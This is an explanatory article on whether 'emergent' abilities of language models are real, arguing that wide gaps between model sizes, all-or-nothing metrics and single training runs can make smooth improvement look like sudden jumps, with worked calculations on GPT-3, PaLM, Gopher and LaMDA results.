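# How few model sizes and single training runs can make language model abilities appear to jump

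## How an ability is judged to appear suddenly

In the most widely used sense, an emergent ability of a language model is one that large models have and smaller models lack. Interest in such abilities grew out of results like those for GPT-3, a set of models that OpenAI described in 2020. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the well-known example of three-digit addition. The model with 6 billion parameters answered 1% of the problems correctly, the one with 13 billion answered 8%, and the one with 175 billion answered 80%. Many researchers interpret such results as the sudden appearance of a skill. But GPT-3 has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and such claims usually rest on one training run at each size, so some of the suddenness may come from the gaps between sizes or from luck.

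### Sizes, runs and scores

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is the number of parameters. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) that training takes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the standard estimate C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, this gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs.

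Developers often use one recipe to train a model family, a set of models of different sizes. The Llama-2 family, for example, has models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Sharing a recipe makes the models comparable, though it may not suit them all equally well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried many training settings at each of several sizes. Only 7.9% of the settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A lightly tuned recipe can therefore limit the performance of the smallest models most.

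A scaling curve plots performance against model size or training compute. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so the step from 1 to 10 billion parameters is as wide as the step from 10 to 100 billion. Each factor of ten is a decade. The model sizes that were trained and tested form the scale grid, and the gap between neighbouring sizes is the grid spacing. A jump here means a large rise in performance between two neighbouring sizes on the grid, whatever its cause.

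At the start of training, the software fills the network with random initial weights and shuffles the training text. A number called the seed fixes both choices, so the same recipe produces a different model when the seed changes. Differences between runs that differ only in their seed are called seed variance. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the researchers trained 300-million-parameter models five times with only the initial weights varied, five times with only the data order varied, and five times with both varied. Varying either one alone produced nearly as much spread in the final loss as varying both.

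Models can be scored by exact-match accuracy or by cross-entropy loss. Exact-match accuracy is the share of answers that match the correct one completely. Cross-entropy loss depends on the probability the model gave to the correct answer. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. For example, if three models of increasing size are asked for 15 + 23, they might give "38" probabilities of 1%, 20% and 60%. If each model outputs its most likely answer, and that answer is wrong for the first two, their accuracy scores are 0, 0 and 1, while their losses are 4.6, 1.6 and 0.5. Only the loss shows the improvement from the first model to the second.

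### The definition of 2022

Most of the literature uses the definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". On a scaling curve, performance should be near random up to a critical threshold and well above random beyond it. One of the paper's examples is an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that many research groups assembled. GPT-3's score stays close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rises at 13 billion parameters. The score of LaMDA, a Google model family, rises at 68 billion.

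"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" treats the model size at which an ability appears as dependent on both the task and how the model was built and trained. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter model from Google's PaLM family scored above chance, while the much larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models stayed near it.

Researchers judge mostly by eye whether a curve fits the definition. Two of the co-authors sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand, and they acknowledged that "near-random" leaves room for judgement. About 40 tasks fitted no category, some because they had too few test questions.

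The BIG-Bench team also proposed a formula that divides the difference between the best and worst scores by the typical step in score between models of neighbouring size (the square root of the median squared step). Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, apply it to four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, where the range is 85, the typical step is 10 and the result is 8.5. They use the example to criticise a later study that required a value above 100. A more basic weakness is that the formula uses only the order of the model sizes, so a rise across a twofold gap in size counts as much as the same rise across a tenfold gap. The result also depends on the number of models, and 101 models that improve in equal steps give a value of 100 even though their scores rise in a straight line.

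The definition spread quickly. According to *Emergence* (2025), a review that covers fields from physics to computer science, later works have cited the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues more than 5,500 times. Some descriptions of the idea now add the word "suddenly". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, credits Wei and colleagues with the idea that emergent abilities "appear suddenly". Their one-sentence definition doesn't include that word, but it does fit the curves they describe, which is how several different claims came to be grouped together.

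### Four claims behind one plot

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, drew two properties out of the claims they set out to criticise. One is sharpness: the ability goes from missing to present "seemingly instantaneously". The other is unpredictability: it does so at a scale that nobody seems able to foresee. Sharpness covers both a steep rise and an actual break, and it presupposes that the ability was missing to begin with. Researchers therefore use a single plot to support any of four claims:

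- **Absence.** Models below some size lack the ability and models above it have it.
- **Steepness.** Performance climbs over a narrow range of scale.
- **Discontinuity.** Performance leaps at a point, with no intermediate values.
- **Unpredictability.** Nobody could have foreseen the rise from the smaller models.

Showing that an ability is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones takes the least data, since two models can establish it. But Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, grants in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that models with one or two parameters would perform at random on most tasks, so most abilities count as emergent in an uninteresting way. Whether an ability counts as absent also depends on the metric. Wei and colleagues examined six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA models with up to 27 billion parameters had close to random accuracy.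 On all six, cross-entropy loss was already improving over those sizes.

A convenient measure of steepness is the transition width, the range of scale over which performance climbs from 10% to 90% of its full rise. It is measured in decades, or factors of ten. Some critics have blamed the logarithmic axis for the steep look of published curves. Wei replied by redrawing one curve on a linear axis, where the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters remained visible. He also defended the logarithmic axis, arguing that developers increase model size by multiples, as with PaLM's 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. But a linear axis can also make a rise look gentle. GPT-3's climb from 8% to 80% in three-digit addition covers little more than one decade on a logarithmic axis, but more than nine-tenths of the width of a linear axis that starts at zero.

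The strongest claim is that an ability appears discontinuously, and a scaling curve cannot establish this. Wei repeats an objector's point that it seems unlikely that a model with 1,000,000 parameters would score 50% and one with 1,000,001 would score 90%. Nobody trains models that close in size, so a jump between two sizes shows only that performance rose somewhere between them. A sudden rise and a gradual one would leave the same two points on the plot. Wei allows that the improvement might turn out to be smooth if enough sizes were tested, but says that performance would still be flat below some threshold and that extrapolating from the flat part would not reveal the rise.

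That reply relies on unpredictability, which depends on forecasting methods as much as on models. Steep rises can sometimes be predicted. Ruan and colleagues could often forecast where a rise would begin from models that scored only slightly above chance, even for tasks on the 2022 list. Performance can also be unpredictable without rising suddenly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. The other 28 included tasks on which performance rose late and steeply, fell with scale, changed direction, scattered widely or showed no trend.

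Showing that a curve is smooth does not settle whether an ability can be forecast. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, raised this objection to Schaeffer and colleagues in Quanta Magazine (2024). Li argued that their account did not explain how to tell in advance which metrics would improve abruptly, or when, and "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable".

### What can make a gradual rise look like a jump

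Schaeffer and colleagues argued that three factors could fully explain sharp and unpredictable changes, even if the underlying models improve smoothly. The factors are the choice of metric, too few test questions to measure small models, and too few large models.

The metric matters because exact match counts an answer as right only if every token is right. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, accuracy rises from 3% to 59%. Over 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities that Wei labelled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading.

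The number of questions sets the test-set resolution, the smallest difference in performance that the test can detect. With 100 questions, scores move in steps of one percentage point. A model that can solve one problem in a thousand will then score zero about nine times in ten, and will look the same on the curve as a model with no ability. Some BIG-Bench tasks have even fewer questions. One on logical arguments, which Wei and colleagues count as emergent, has 32, so scores move in steps of about three points. More measurement solves this problem. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) used very large numbers of answers from small models and found consistent improvement where ordinary tests had shown almost none.

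Testing too few large models can make an ability appear to jump. If nobody trains a model in the range where performance climbs, the plot shows several points near the floor, one point high up and none between. Schaeffer and colleagues described this as a shortage of large models, which is where published studies tend to have the fewest sizes. But the same thing happens at any scale if the gaps between model sizes are wide compared with the range over which performance climbs.

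"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric and the number of test questions could make abilities appear to jump in GPT-3 and its instruction-following variant InstructGPT. In March 2023 outsiders could query four sizes: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. The same outputs showed smooth improvement with size when they were scored by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens of an answer need changing, instead of accuracy. When accuracy was kept but measured on more test problems, all the models performed above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as the paper had predicted.

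None of these tests added a model size, so none tested the third factor directly. Outsiders had access to four sizes and could not create a fifth. The closest the study comes is a remark in an appendix that the artificially induced jump in small image classifiers looks more convincing "when combined with sparse sampling of model sizes".

Berti and colleagues point out that the plot with extra test problems uses a logarithmic vertical axis, which flattens large rises. On the longer answers, accuracy still rises from below 10% to nearly 100% between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference in size with no model in between. Testing on more problems showed that the small models scored above zero, but it could not show how accuracy changes between those two sizes.

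In their preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". They softened this claim in the published version, writing that the choice of metric is possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities and that others might genuinely appear abruptly.

Seed variance is a fourth factor, which their list does not include. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, observe that scaling curves usually plot one training run per size. Suppose that outcomes on a task are bimodal, with some runs learning it and others not, and that half the runs succeed at each of two neighbouring sizes. With one run per size, there is a one-in-four chance that the smaller model fails and the larger succeeds, in which case the plot shows a jump even though scale made no difference. In their experiments, the same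 data and settings produced sudden curves with some seeds and steady ones with others.

Using the same seed at every size is common, but it does not control for differences between seeds, because the initial weights that one seed produces at two different sizes have no meaningful relation to each other, as Zhao and colleagues note. A smoother metric may not help either, because the two clusters in their experiments remained visible when they measured loss. The problem most weakens claims that small models lack an ability, because if one small model fails at a task, we can't tell from a single run whether the cause is its size or its seed.

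## What wide gaps between sizes do to a smooth curve

Schaeffer and colleagues could not test how much of a jump comes from having too few model sizes, but simple arithmetic can give a good estimate. Most open model families have only three to five sizes. Ruan and colleagues point out that when only five models span many orders of magnitude, a smooth S-shaped rise can look discontinuous if it is steep enough. How often this happens depends on the width of the transition, w, and the spacing between model sizes, D, both measured in decades (factors of ten) on the logarithmic size axis. The calculations below are original unless a source is credited.

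### How often a grid misses a rise

Suppose the sizes in a model family are evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis, a distance D apart, and the rise has width w. Developers usually choose sizes without knowing where the rise on a particular task will fall, so it is reasonable to treat the position of the grid as random. On average, w/D grid points fall inside the rise. If w is smaller than D, at most one point can fall inside, so one does with probability w/D and none does with probability 1 − w/D.

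If a rise has a width w of 0.5 decades, model size grows by a factor of about 3.2 across it. When each model is ten times the size of the last, the spacing D is 1 decade, and half the time no model falls inside the rise. The plot then has one model below 10% of the full rise and the next above 90%. When each model is twice the size of the last, D is about 0.3 decades and w/D is about 1.7, so at least one model always falls inside the rise, and about two-thirds of the time two do.

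The table gives the probability of missing a rise entirely for several widths and spacings.

| Transition width | Twofold spacing | Fourfold spacing | Tenfold spacing | Thirtyfold spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 decades (1.8-fold) | 17% | 58% | 75% | 83% |
| 0.5 decades (3.2-fold) | 0% | 17% | 50% | 66% |
| 1 decade (tenfold) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 32% |

These figures understate how often a plot will look abrupt. If exactly one point falls inside the rise, it splits the climb into two steps, and one of them must cover at least 40% of the full rise. Even on a twofold grid, one doubling can take performance from 21% to 79% of the full rise if the curve is logistic (a standard S-shape) with a width of 0.5 decades. But the plot then has intermediate values, so a reader can see that performance climbs over a range of model sizes.

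The same arithmetic applies when the horizontal axis shows training compute. If developers increase training tokens in proportion to parameters, compute grows as the square of model size. A tenfold gap in size then becomes a hundredfold gap in compute. Measured in decades, the gap and the width of the rise both double, so w/D stays the same.

Missed rises matter more when researchers search a large collection of tasks for abrupt curves. If 200 tasks each had a smooth rise half a decade wide, scattered at random over the range of sizes, a model family with tenfold spacing would miss about 100 of the rises. A list of the most abrupt tasks would depend partly on which sizes the developer trained, and a second family with sizes in between would produce a different list. Schaeffer and colleagues raised a related worry about BIG-Bench. With 220 tasks, several metrics per task and several model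 families, some combinations are likely to look emergent by chance. They suspected that earlier claims had not allowed for this.

### What two neighbouring points establish

Suppose that a model with N₁ parameters scores at the floor and the next model in the family, with N₂ parameters, scores at the ceiling. If both scores are typical of their sizes and performance never falls as size increases from N₁ to N₂, the whole climb must lie between those two sizes. It therefore spans at most log₁₀(N₂/N₁) decades of parameter count.

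When a model performs much better than the next smaller one tested, the improvement may have happened over any part of the gap between their sizes, however narrow. If the two models have 10 and 100 billion parameters, performance might jump at 12 billion, jump at 90 billion or climb steadily from one size to the other.

The two points establish even less if the larger model is above the floor but well short of the ceiling. Wei and colleagues include such a case from Gopher, a DeepMind model family. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer questions truthfully, the smaller Gopher models stayed at chance and the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored a little more than 20 points above it. The two scores give an interval for where performance leaves the floor, but they put no upper bound on the width of the rise, because it may continue beyond the largest model.

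Published thresholds usually give only the upper end of the range of model sizes in which an ability could have appeared. Wei and colleagues list an "emergent scale" for each ability, given as a single model size and a single amount of compute. For Word in Context, a test of word meaning, the listed size is 540 billion parameters, which is the size of the largest PaLM model, and the next largest has 62 billion. The data therefore show that PaLM's performance rose above chance somewhere between 62 and 540 billion parameters, a nearly ninefold range.

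Reading thresholds as intervals can also remove apparent disagreements. The same list has three entries for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They cover different groups of subjects and put the threshold at 175 billion parameters for GPT-3, 280 billion for Gopher and 70 billion for Chinchilla, another DeepMind model. But Wei and colleagues report that in all three families, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average across subjects. If that holds for each group of subjects, the rise could have come at the same size in all three families, anywhere between 10 and 70 billion parameters. The families may still differ, since they were trained on different amounts of data, but these numbers are not enough to establish that.

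The larger model size at the end of a gap is also too high an estimate of where the rise happens. If a narrow rise is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap on a logarithmic axis, the estimate is too high by half the gap on average. When sizes are spaced tenfold apart, it is too high by a typical factor of 3.2, and by as much as 10.

Wei and colleagues recognised that the model size at which an ability appears depends on how developers train the model. But training one more model of intermediate size by the same method could also lower the listed threshold.

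### A smooth law with a late rise

A simple mathematical model predicts how wide a rise should be. Schaeffer and colleagues used it to illustrate their argument, and *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* derives a general version. The model assumes that a language model's loss on each token of the correct answer falls as a power of the number of parameters, N. For token i, the loss is cᵢN⁻ᵃ, where cᵢ reflects how hard the token is and the exponent a sets how fast the loss falls.

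By the definition of cross-entropy loss, the model then gives the correct token a probability of exp(−cᵢN⁻ᵃ). Under exact match, the probabilities multiply and the exponents add:

accuracy = exp(−cN⁻ᵃ), where c is the sum of all the cᵢ.

The derivation assumes that a large enough model would get every token right and that the loss on every token falls with the same exponent.

The transition width follows in two steps. Accuracy is 10% when cN⁻ᵃ equals ln 10, or about 2.303, and 90% when it equals −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. Between those points cN⁻ᵃ shrinks by a factor of 21.9, so N has to grow by a factor of 21.9 raised to the power 1/a. Taking the base-10 logarithm gives

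w = log₁₀(21.9)/a ≈ 1.34/a decades.

The constant c has dropped out, so the width depends only on the exponent. An exponent of 1 gives a width of 1.34 decades, and an exponent of 0.5 gives 2.68. The constant does affect the curve's location, because accuracy reaches 50% at N = (c/ln 2)^(1/a). An answer with ten times as many equally hard tokens therefore moves the curve to the right by 1/a decades and leaves its shape unchanged.

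Long answers commonly make abilities appear to improve more sharply. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, explains this with coins. As the probability of heads on a single coin increases, the probability that all k coins land heads rises much more sharply. With one coin, the probability of success goes from 10% to 90% as the probability of heads goes from 0.1 to 0.9, while with 20 coins the same rise happens between about 0.89 and 0.995.

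The difference arises because the post plots success against the probability of getting one step right, while a scaling curve plots it against model size. Under the power law, gains in per-token probability shrink as that probability nears 1. To raise accuracy from 10% to 90%, the loss per token has to fall from 2.303 to 0.105 for a one-token answer, and from 0.115 to 0.0053 for a 20-token answer. Both are 21.9-fold reductions, so both require multiplying model size by the same factor.

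Longer answers make the flat part of the curve more visible. For a short answer, accuracy may be close to zero only at sizes below the smallest model tested. A longer answer keeps accuracy close to zero at some of the tested sizes too, so the plot shows a flat stretch that makes the later rise look sudden.

Suppose the exponent is 1 and a model with 1 billion parameters has an accuracy of 0.01%. Doubling the size then changes the accuracy to its square root, so models with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 billion parameters score 0.01%, 1%, 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%. A family with tenfold spacing, at 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, scores 0.01%, 40% and 91%. An accuracy of 0.01% would appear as zero on an ordinary test, so a plot of the second family would show a model with no ability followed by one that solves two problems in five. Both families lie on the same smooth curve, and the wider spacing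 makes the rise look like a jump here even though the 10-billion-parameter model falls partway up it.

The formula also limits how much wide gaps can explain. If the exponent is below 1.34, the rise spans more than a tenfold range of model sizes, so a grid with tenfold spacing always has at least one point inside it. A rise that spans only about a threefold range would need an exponent of about 2.7. Some well-known jumps fit lower exponents. GPT-3's climb from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition, for example, fits an exponent of about 0.93.

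Real benchmarks often follow this curve. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues fitted the same formula to 12 benchmarks, using training compute instead of model size. Their experiments covered 48 compute budgets and models with up to 17 billion parameters. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counted as zero. Fits to the smaller budgets predicted accuracy at up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error of about two percentage points.

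But those fits left out scores less than five points above chance, because such scores vary too much. The fits therefore provide little evidence about the bottom of the curve, where claims of emergence place the threshold. Krajewski and colleagues also warn that scores on some tasks can still look step-like, including tasks that combine several skills or give credit only above a cutoff.

Accuracy on other tasks does rise faster than the formula allows. Under the formula, ln(−ln accuracy) = ln c − a ln N, so plotting ln(−ln accuracy) against ln N gives a straight line. If the line bends downwards as N grows, the exponent a is increasing with size. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* found this bend on five of eight BIG-Bench tasks that ask models to pick up unusual patterns from examples. The other three had too few usable measurements to tell. The evidence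 is modest, because each task had only 20 questions and the largest model had 2.4 billion parameters, but it means that an exponent measured on small models can overstate the width of the rise.

Needing to get several steps right does not explain the acceleration. The same paper proves that if each step follows the power law with its own exponent, the line bends the other way, because the slowest-improving step increasingly limits the whole answer. The paper suggests instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as size increases. A two-mechanism curve fitted the five tasks better, but the paper did not check whether the models contain these mechanisms. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises across model sizes even in the probability of the correct token.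 A steep rise can therefore remain after a change of metric, and wide gaps between sizes may not account for all the steepness.

### Dips and reversals between sizes

If performance falls as well as rises between neighbouring sizes, testing only widely spaced sizes can make an erratic curve look like a clean step. Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008) measured this effect in infant development. In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, they took daily records of 32 motor skills during the first 18 months of life and deleted observations to imitate studies that check on a child every 2 to 31 days.

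One infant gained and lost the ability to stand unsupported over several weeks, switching 21 times. With monthly observations, the record showed a single change from not standing to standing, just like the record of another infant who had made the change overnight. Across the skills, observations more than seven days apart severely distorted the recorded pattern of development. Estimates of when a skill began also became less accurate. They were usually too late, but sometimes too early because an observation happened to fall on a day when the infant performed the skill.

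Wide gaps can also hide real steps. Adolph and colleagues describe studies in which researchers measured infants' height every day and found that it could increase by 1.65 centimetres in a single day, after days or weeks without growth. Measurements taken every few months produce a smooth growth chart. Similarly, a scaling curve that looks gradual when the model sizes are far apart could consist of several small jumps.

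The comparison with language models is imperfect because the infant studies follow one child over time, while each model size is a separate training run. A dip between two sizes could therefore come from the random seed as well as from the size. But scaling curves do dip, and performance on some of the tasks that Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined got worse or changed direction as models grew. If performance can reverse, two neighbouring points no longer show that the whole rise happened between them, since a smaller model might have had the ability and a larger one lost it.

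Sound engineers avoid such errors by using the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, which states that a signal can be reconstructed if the sampling rate is more than twice its highest frequency. Adolph and colleagues explain that this rule is hard to apply to child development because researchers would need to know how quickly a skill changes before choosing how often to observe it. Researchers who study scaling have the same problem, since they need to know the width of a transition to choose a grid of model sizes but can't measure that width without a grid.

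### Why no grid can prove a break

Training more sizes can narrow the interval in which a rise takes place but cannot reduce it to a point, so some continuous curve will always pass through all the scores. If performance goes from floor to ceiling between 10 and 11 billion parameters, the climb is at most 0.04 decades wide, which is extraordinarily steep but could still be continuous. A single score halfway up, however, rules out one leap from floor to ceiling if it is typical of its size, though it leaves open two smaller leaps.

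Random variation in the scores makes a break even harder to prove. Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, studied statistical tests for discontinuities in economic data, such as a sudden change in average birth weight between mothers who do not smoke and mothers who smoke very little. If a smooth relationship can be arbitrarily steep, it can be practically indistinguishable from a break. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will then detect a real break no more than 5% of the time, which makes it useless. The problem goes away if researchers can limit in advance how steep a smooth relationship could be.

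It is also unclear what a discontinuity would mean for language models, because mathematicians define continuity for quantities that can vary by arbitrarily small amounts, and model size cannot. A network has a whole number of layers, and each layer has a whole number of attention heads, the units that relate each token to the others. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, each model has four more layers than the one before. By the paper's formula, the eighth model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or about 1.5 billion parameters, and the ninth has 36 layers with 38 heads each, or about 2.4 billion. A developer could train sizes in between, but adding even one layer to the smaller model would increase its parameter count by about 3%. Smaller changes, such as widening a layer slightly, would still add thousands of parameters at once.

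A claim about width avoids both difficulties. For example, researchers can test with a finite number of models whether performance climbs from 10% to 90% of its full rise within a twofold increase in size. They can also compare the width with the power law's prediction, which is 1.34 decades if results from smaller models suggest an exponent of 1. A climb within only 0.3 decades, or about a twofold increase, would then be strong evidence against the power law for that task, whether or not the curve has a break.

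## The model families behind the best-known jumps

Wide gaps between models can make a smooth curve look like a jump, but whether they did so in the published cases depends on which models developers trained. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues list the sizes, training tokens and training compute of six model families. The table below pairs each family with a well-known jump and gives the gap between the models on either side of it. The ratios, fits and forecasts in this section are original calculations from published numbers.

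| Family | Sizes listed | Example of a claimed jump | Models on either side | Growth in parameters | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8 | MMLU, four- and five-digit arithmetic | 13B and 175B | 13.5 times | 13.6 times |
| Gopher | 4 | TruthfulQA, MMLU | 7.1B and 280B | 39 times | 43 times |
| Chinchilla | 4 | MMLU | 7.1B and 70B | 9.9 times | 66 times |
| PaLM | 3 | Word in Context | 62B and 540B | 8.7 times | 8.7 times |
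| Anthropic | 4 | Judging whether its own answers are right | 12B and 52B | 4.3 times | 4.3 times |
| LaMDA | 13 | Arithmetic | 29B and 69B | 2.4 times | 5.2 times |

(B stands for billion parameters. The appendix misprints the compute of the largest Anthropic model by a factor of ten, so the table uses the value from the paper's main text.)

In every family except LaMDA, the jump falls between the two largest models, which is also the widest gap between sizes. From GPT-3's first model to its seventh, each is at most 2.8 times the size of the one before, but the eighth is 13.5 times the size of the seventh. Gopher and Chinchilla have earlier gaps of 3.4 and 5.1 times.

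Larger models are more capable, so some abilities would first appear in a family's largest models however the sizes were spaced. But a wider gap between sizes also contains more rises in performance. If smooth rises were spread evenly along the logarithmic size axis, 36% of those within GPT-3's range would be centred in the last of its seven gaps, between its two largest models. The share would be 45% for Chinchilla and 56% for Gopher.

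Outside BIG-Bench, Wei and colleagues give a specific threshold for nine few-shot abilities, which are tasks that a model does after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. Seven of these thresholds are at the largest model in the family, so the only evidence that performance rose at all in those cases is the score of one model, trained once.

Chinchilla's last step also increases both model size and training data. The 7.1-billion-parameter model was trained on 199 billion tokens and the 70-billion-parameter model on 1.34 trillion, so compute grows by 1.8 orders of magnitude, much more than parameters do. The larger model's higher MMLU score could come from the extra parameters, the extra text or both.

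Comparisons between subjects have the same weakness. Wei and colleagues divided MMLU into four groups of subjects and found that social science had the "highest level of emergence" in Gopher and Chinchilla, while science and mathematics had the lowest. In both families, the second-largest model scored close to 25% in all four groups, the score expected from guessing. Each jump is therefore roughly the largest model's score minus 25 points, which measures how well that model does in a subject but not how abruptly performance rose.

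### What three PaLM sizes can show

In their 2022 list, Wei and colleagues labelled 25 BIG-Bench tasks as emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA and another 42 as emergent only with PaLM. So 63% of the BIG-Bench tasks they counted as emergent depend on PaLM, a family with three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters).

Three sizes are enough to show that a larger model can do something that a smaller one can't, but they are too few to show much about the shape of the curve. An S-shaped curve has an adjustable floor, ceiling, midpoint and steepness. Even if the floor is known to be chance and the ceiling is assumed to be 100%, fitting the midpoint and steepness uses two of the three scores and leaves only one to check the fit. With sizes about 0.9 decades apart, a smooth rise half a decade wide would fall entirely between two sizes about 45% of the time.

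The flat part of the curve has even less support. The 42 tasks include the 14 on which PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model already scores above chance, so within PaLM, only the smallest model can be in the flat part for those tasks. The long flat stretch comes from GPT-3 and LaMDA, and Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have done better because its training data included more code and more languages, or because it splits numbers into digits. For these 14 tasks, part of the apparent effect of scale is a difference in how the models were built. If the list of 14 is complete, the other 28 tasks rose above chance only at 540 billion parameters, so the evidence for those jumps again comes from a single model.

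### Three-digit addition in GPT-3

OpenAI published exact three-digit addition scores for all eight sizes of GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Each model attempted 2,000 problems after seeing 50 worked examples. From smallest to largest, the models scored 0.15%, 0.45%, 0.30%, 0.55%, 0.75%, 0.90%, 8.4% and 80.4%. The paper called the difference between the two largest models a significant jump on arithmetic tasks.

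The last three scores lie very close to a smooth curve of the form derived in the previous section, accuracy = exp(−cN⁻ᵃ). The values of ln(−ln accuracy) are 1.55, 0.91 and −1.52 for the models with 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. The best straight line through these values, plotted against ln N, gives a = 0.94 and c = 27.9, with N in billions. The fitted curve gives accuracies of 0.94%, 8.2% and 80.4%, compared with actual scores of 0.90%, 8.4% and 80.4%.

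On the same curve, models with 30 and 65 billion parameters would have scored about 32% and 58%. With these two points added, the published plot would have risen through 1%, 8%, 32%, 58% and 80%, and it would probably not have become a standard example of a sudden jump in ability.

This shows that the scores are consistent with a smooth rise but does not prove that the rise was smooth. A curve with two fitted parameters can match any two points, so only the third point tests it.

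The agreement at 6.7 billion parameters may also be partly luck. At 2.7 billion, the curve predicts an accuracy of 0.002%, far less than one correct answer in 2,000, but the model got 15 right. Small models may sometimes get the right answer by guessing a number of about the right size. If guessing yields 0.6% accuracy at every model size, a curve through the two largest models predicts about 29 correct answers at 6.7 billion parameters, compared with the actual 18.

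A harder test is to fit the curve to the models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters and use it to forecast the score at 175 billion. The table gives these forecasts for three-digit addition and subtraction with 50, one or no worked examples.

| Task | Worked examples | 6.7B | 13B | Forecast for 175B | Actual score at 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 50 | 0.90% | 8.4% | 82% | 80.4% |
| Addition | 1 | 0.95% | 15.4% | 95% | 65.5% |
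| Addition | 0 | 0.25% | 1.4% | 32% | 34.2% |
| Subtraction | 50 | 1.05% | 9.2% | 83% | 94.2% |
| Subtraction | 1 | 1.6% | 6.15% | 55% | 78.7% |
| Subtraction | 0 | 0.45% | 1.35% | 17% | 48.3% |

All six forecasts correctly predict a large rise, but they miss its height by 16 points on average. The formula fits the famous example best, so that example alone makes the formula look more accurate than it is. Still, none of the six rows requires anything close to a break. The steepest is subtraction with 50 examples, where the two largest models imply an exponent of about 1.4. That corresponds to a transition width of just under one decade, slightly narrower than the gap between those models.

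### Steep rises across narrow gaps

GPT-3's jump in two-digit addition is harder to explain by the spacing between model sizes. With one worked example, accuracy was 12.1% at 2.7 billion parameters, 19.6% at 6.7 billion, 73.0% at 13 billion and 99.6% at 175 billion. Most of the increase came between the 6.7 and 13 billion parameter models, which differ in size by a factor of only 1.9. With the exponent of 0.94 that fits three-digit addition, a step of that size can raise accuracy by at most 23 points, but accuracy rose by 53. Matching that rise requires an exponent of about 2.5, or a width of roughly half a decade.

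The other two-digit results rose similarly over the same step. With 50 examples, addition went from 11.9% to 55.5% and subtraction from 13.6% to 52.4%. The rise that stayed visible on Wei's linear axis was also between these two models, but on a different arithmetic test.

These results all come from the same two training runs, so they are not independent. If the smaller model was unlucky in how it learned arithmetic, or the larger one lucky, every row would show a steep rise. Neither run looks unusual overall. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, the four largest models scored 62.8%, 67.4%, 70.9% and 78.9% without worked examples, with no jump at 13 billion parameters. But luck could affect one skill without changing general performance, and a single run at each size isn't enough to rule that out.

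LaMDA is the best-known case of an abrupt rise in a family with many sizes. Wei and colleagues list 13 models, from 2.1 million to 137 billion parameters, and above 57 million each is at most 3.4 times the size of the one before. The 11 smallest models span about four orders of magnitude, and all score close to zero on BIG-Bench's arithmetic test. Performance is still close to zero at 29 billion parameters and clearly higher at 69 billion. (The paper's text gives these sizes as 27 and 68 billion.) Because the larger of these two models is only 2.4 times the size of the smaller, adding one more size could move the start of the rise only slightly.

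However, a rise that starts within a narrow range of model sizes can still be wide overall. Suppose LaMDA followed a curve with GPT-3's exponent of 0.94 and scored 0.5% at 29 billion parameters. It would then score about 10% at 69 billion and 29% at 137 billion. On a plot, this would look like a long flat line that suddenly turns upwards, although the full climb from 10% to 90% would take 1.4 decades of parameter count.

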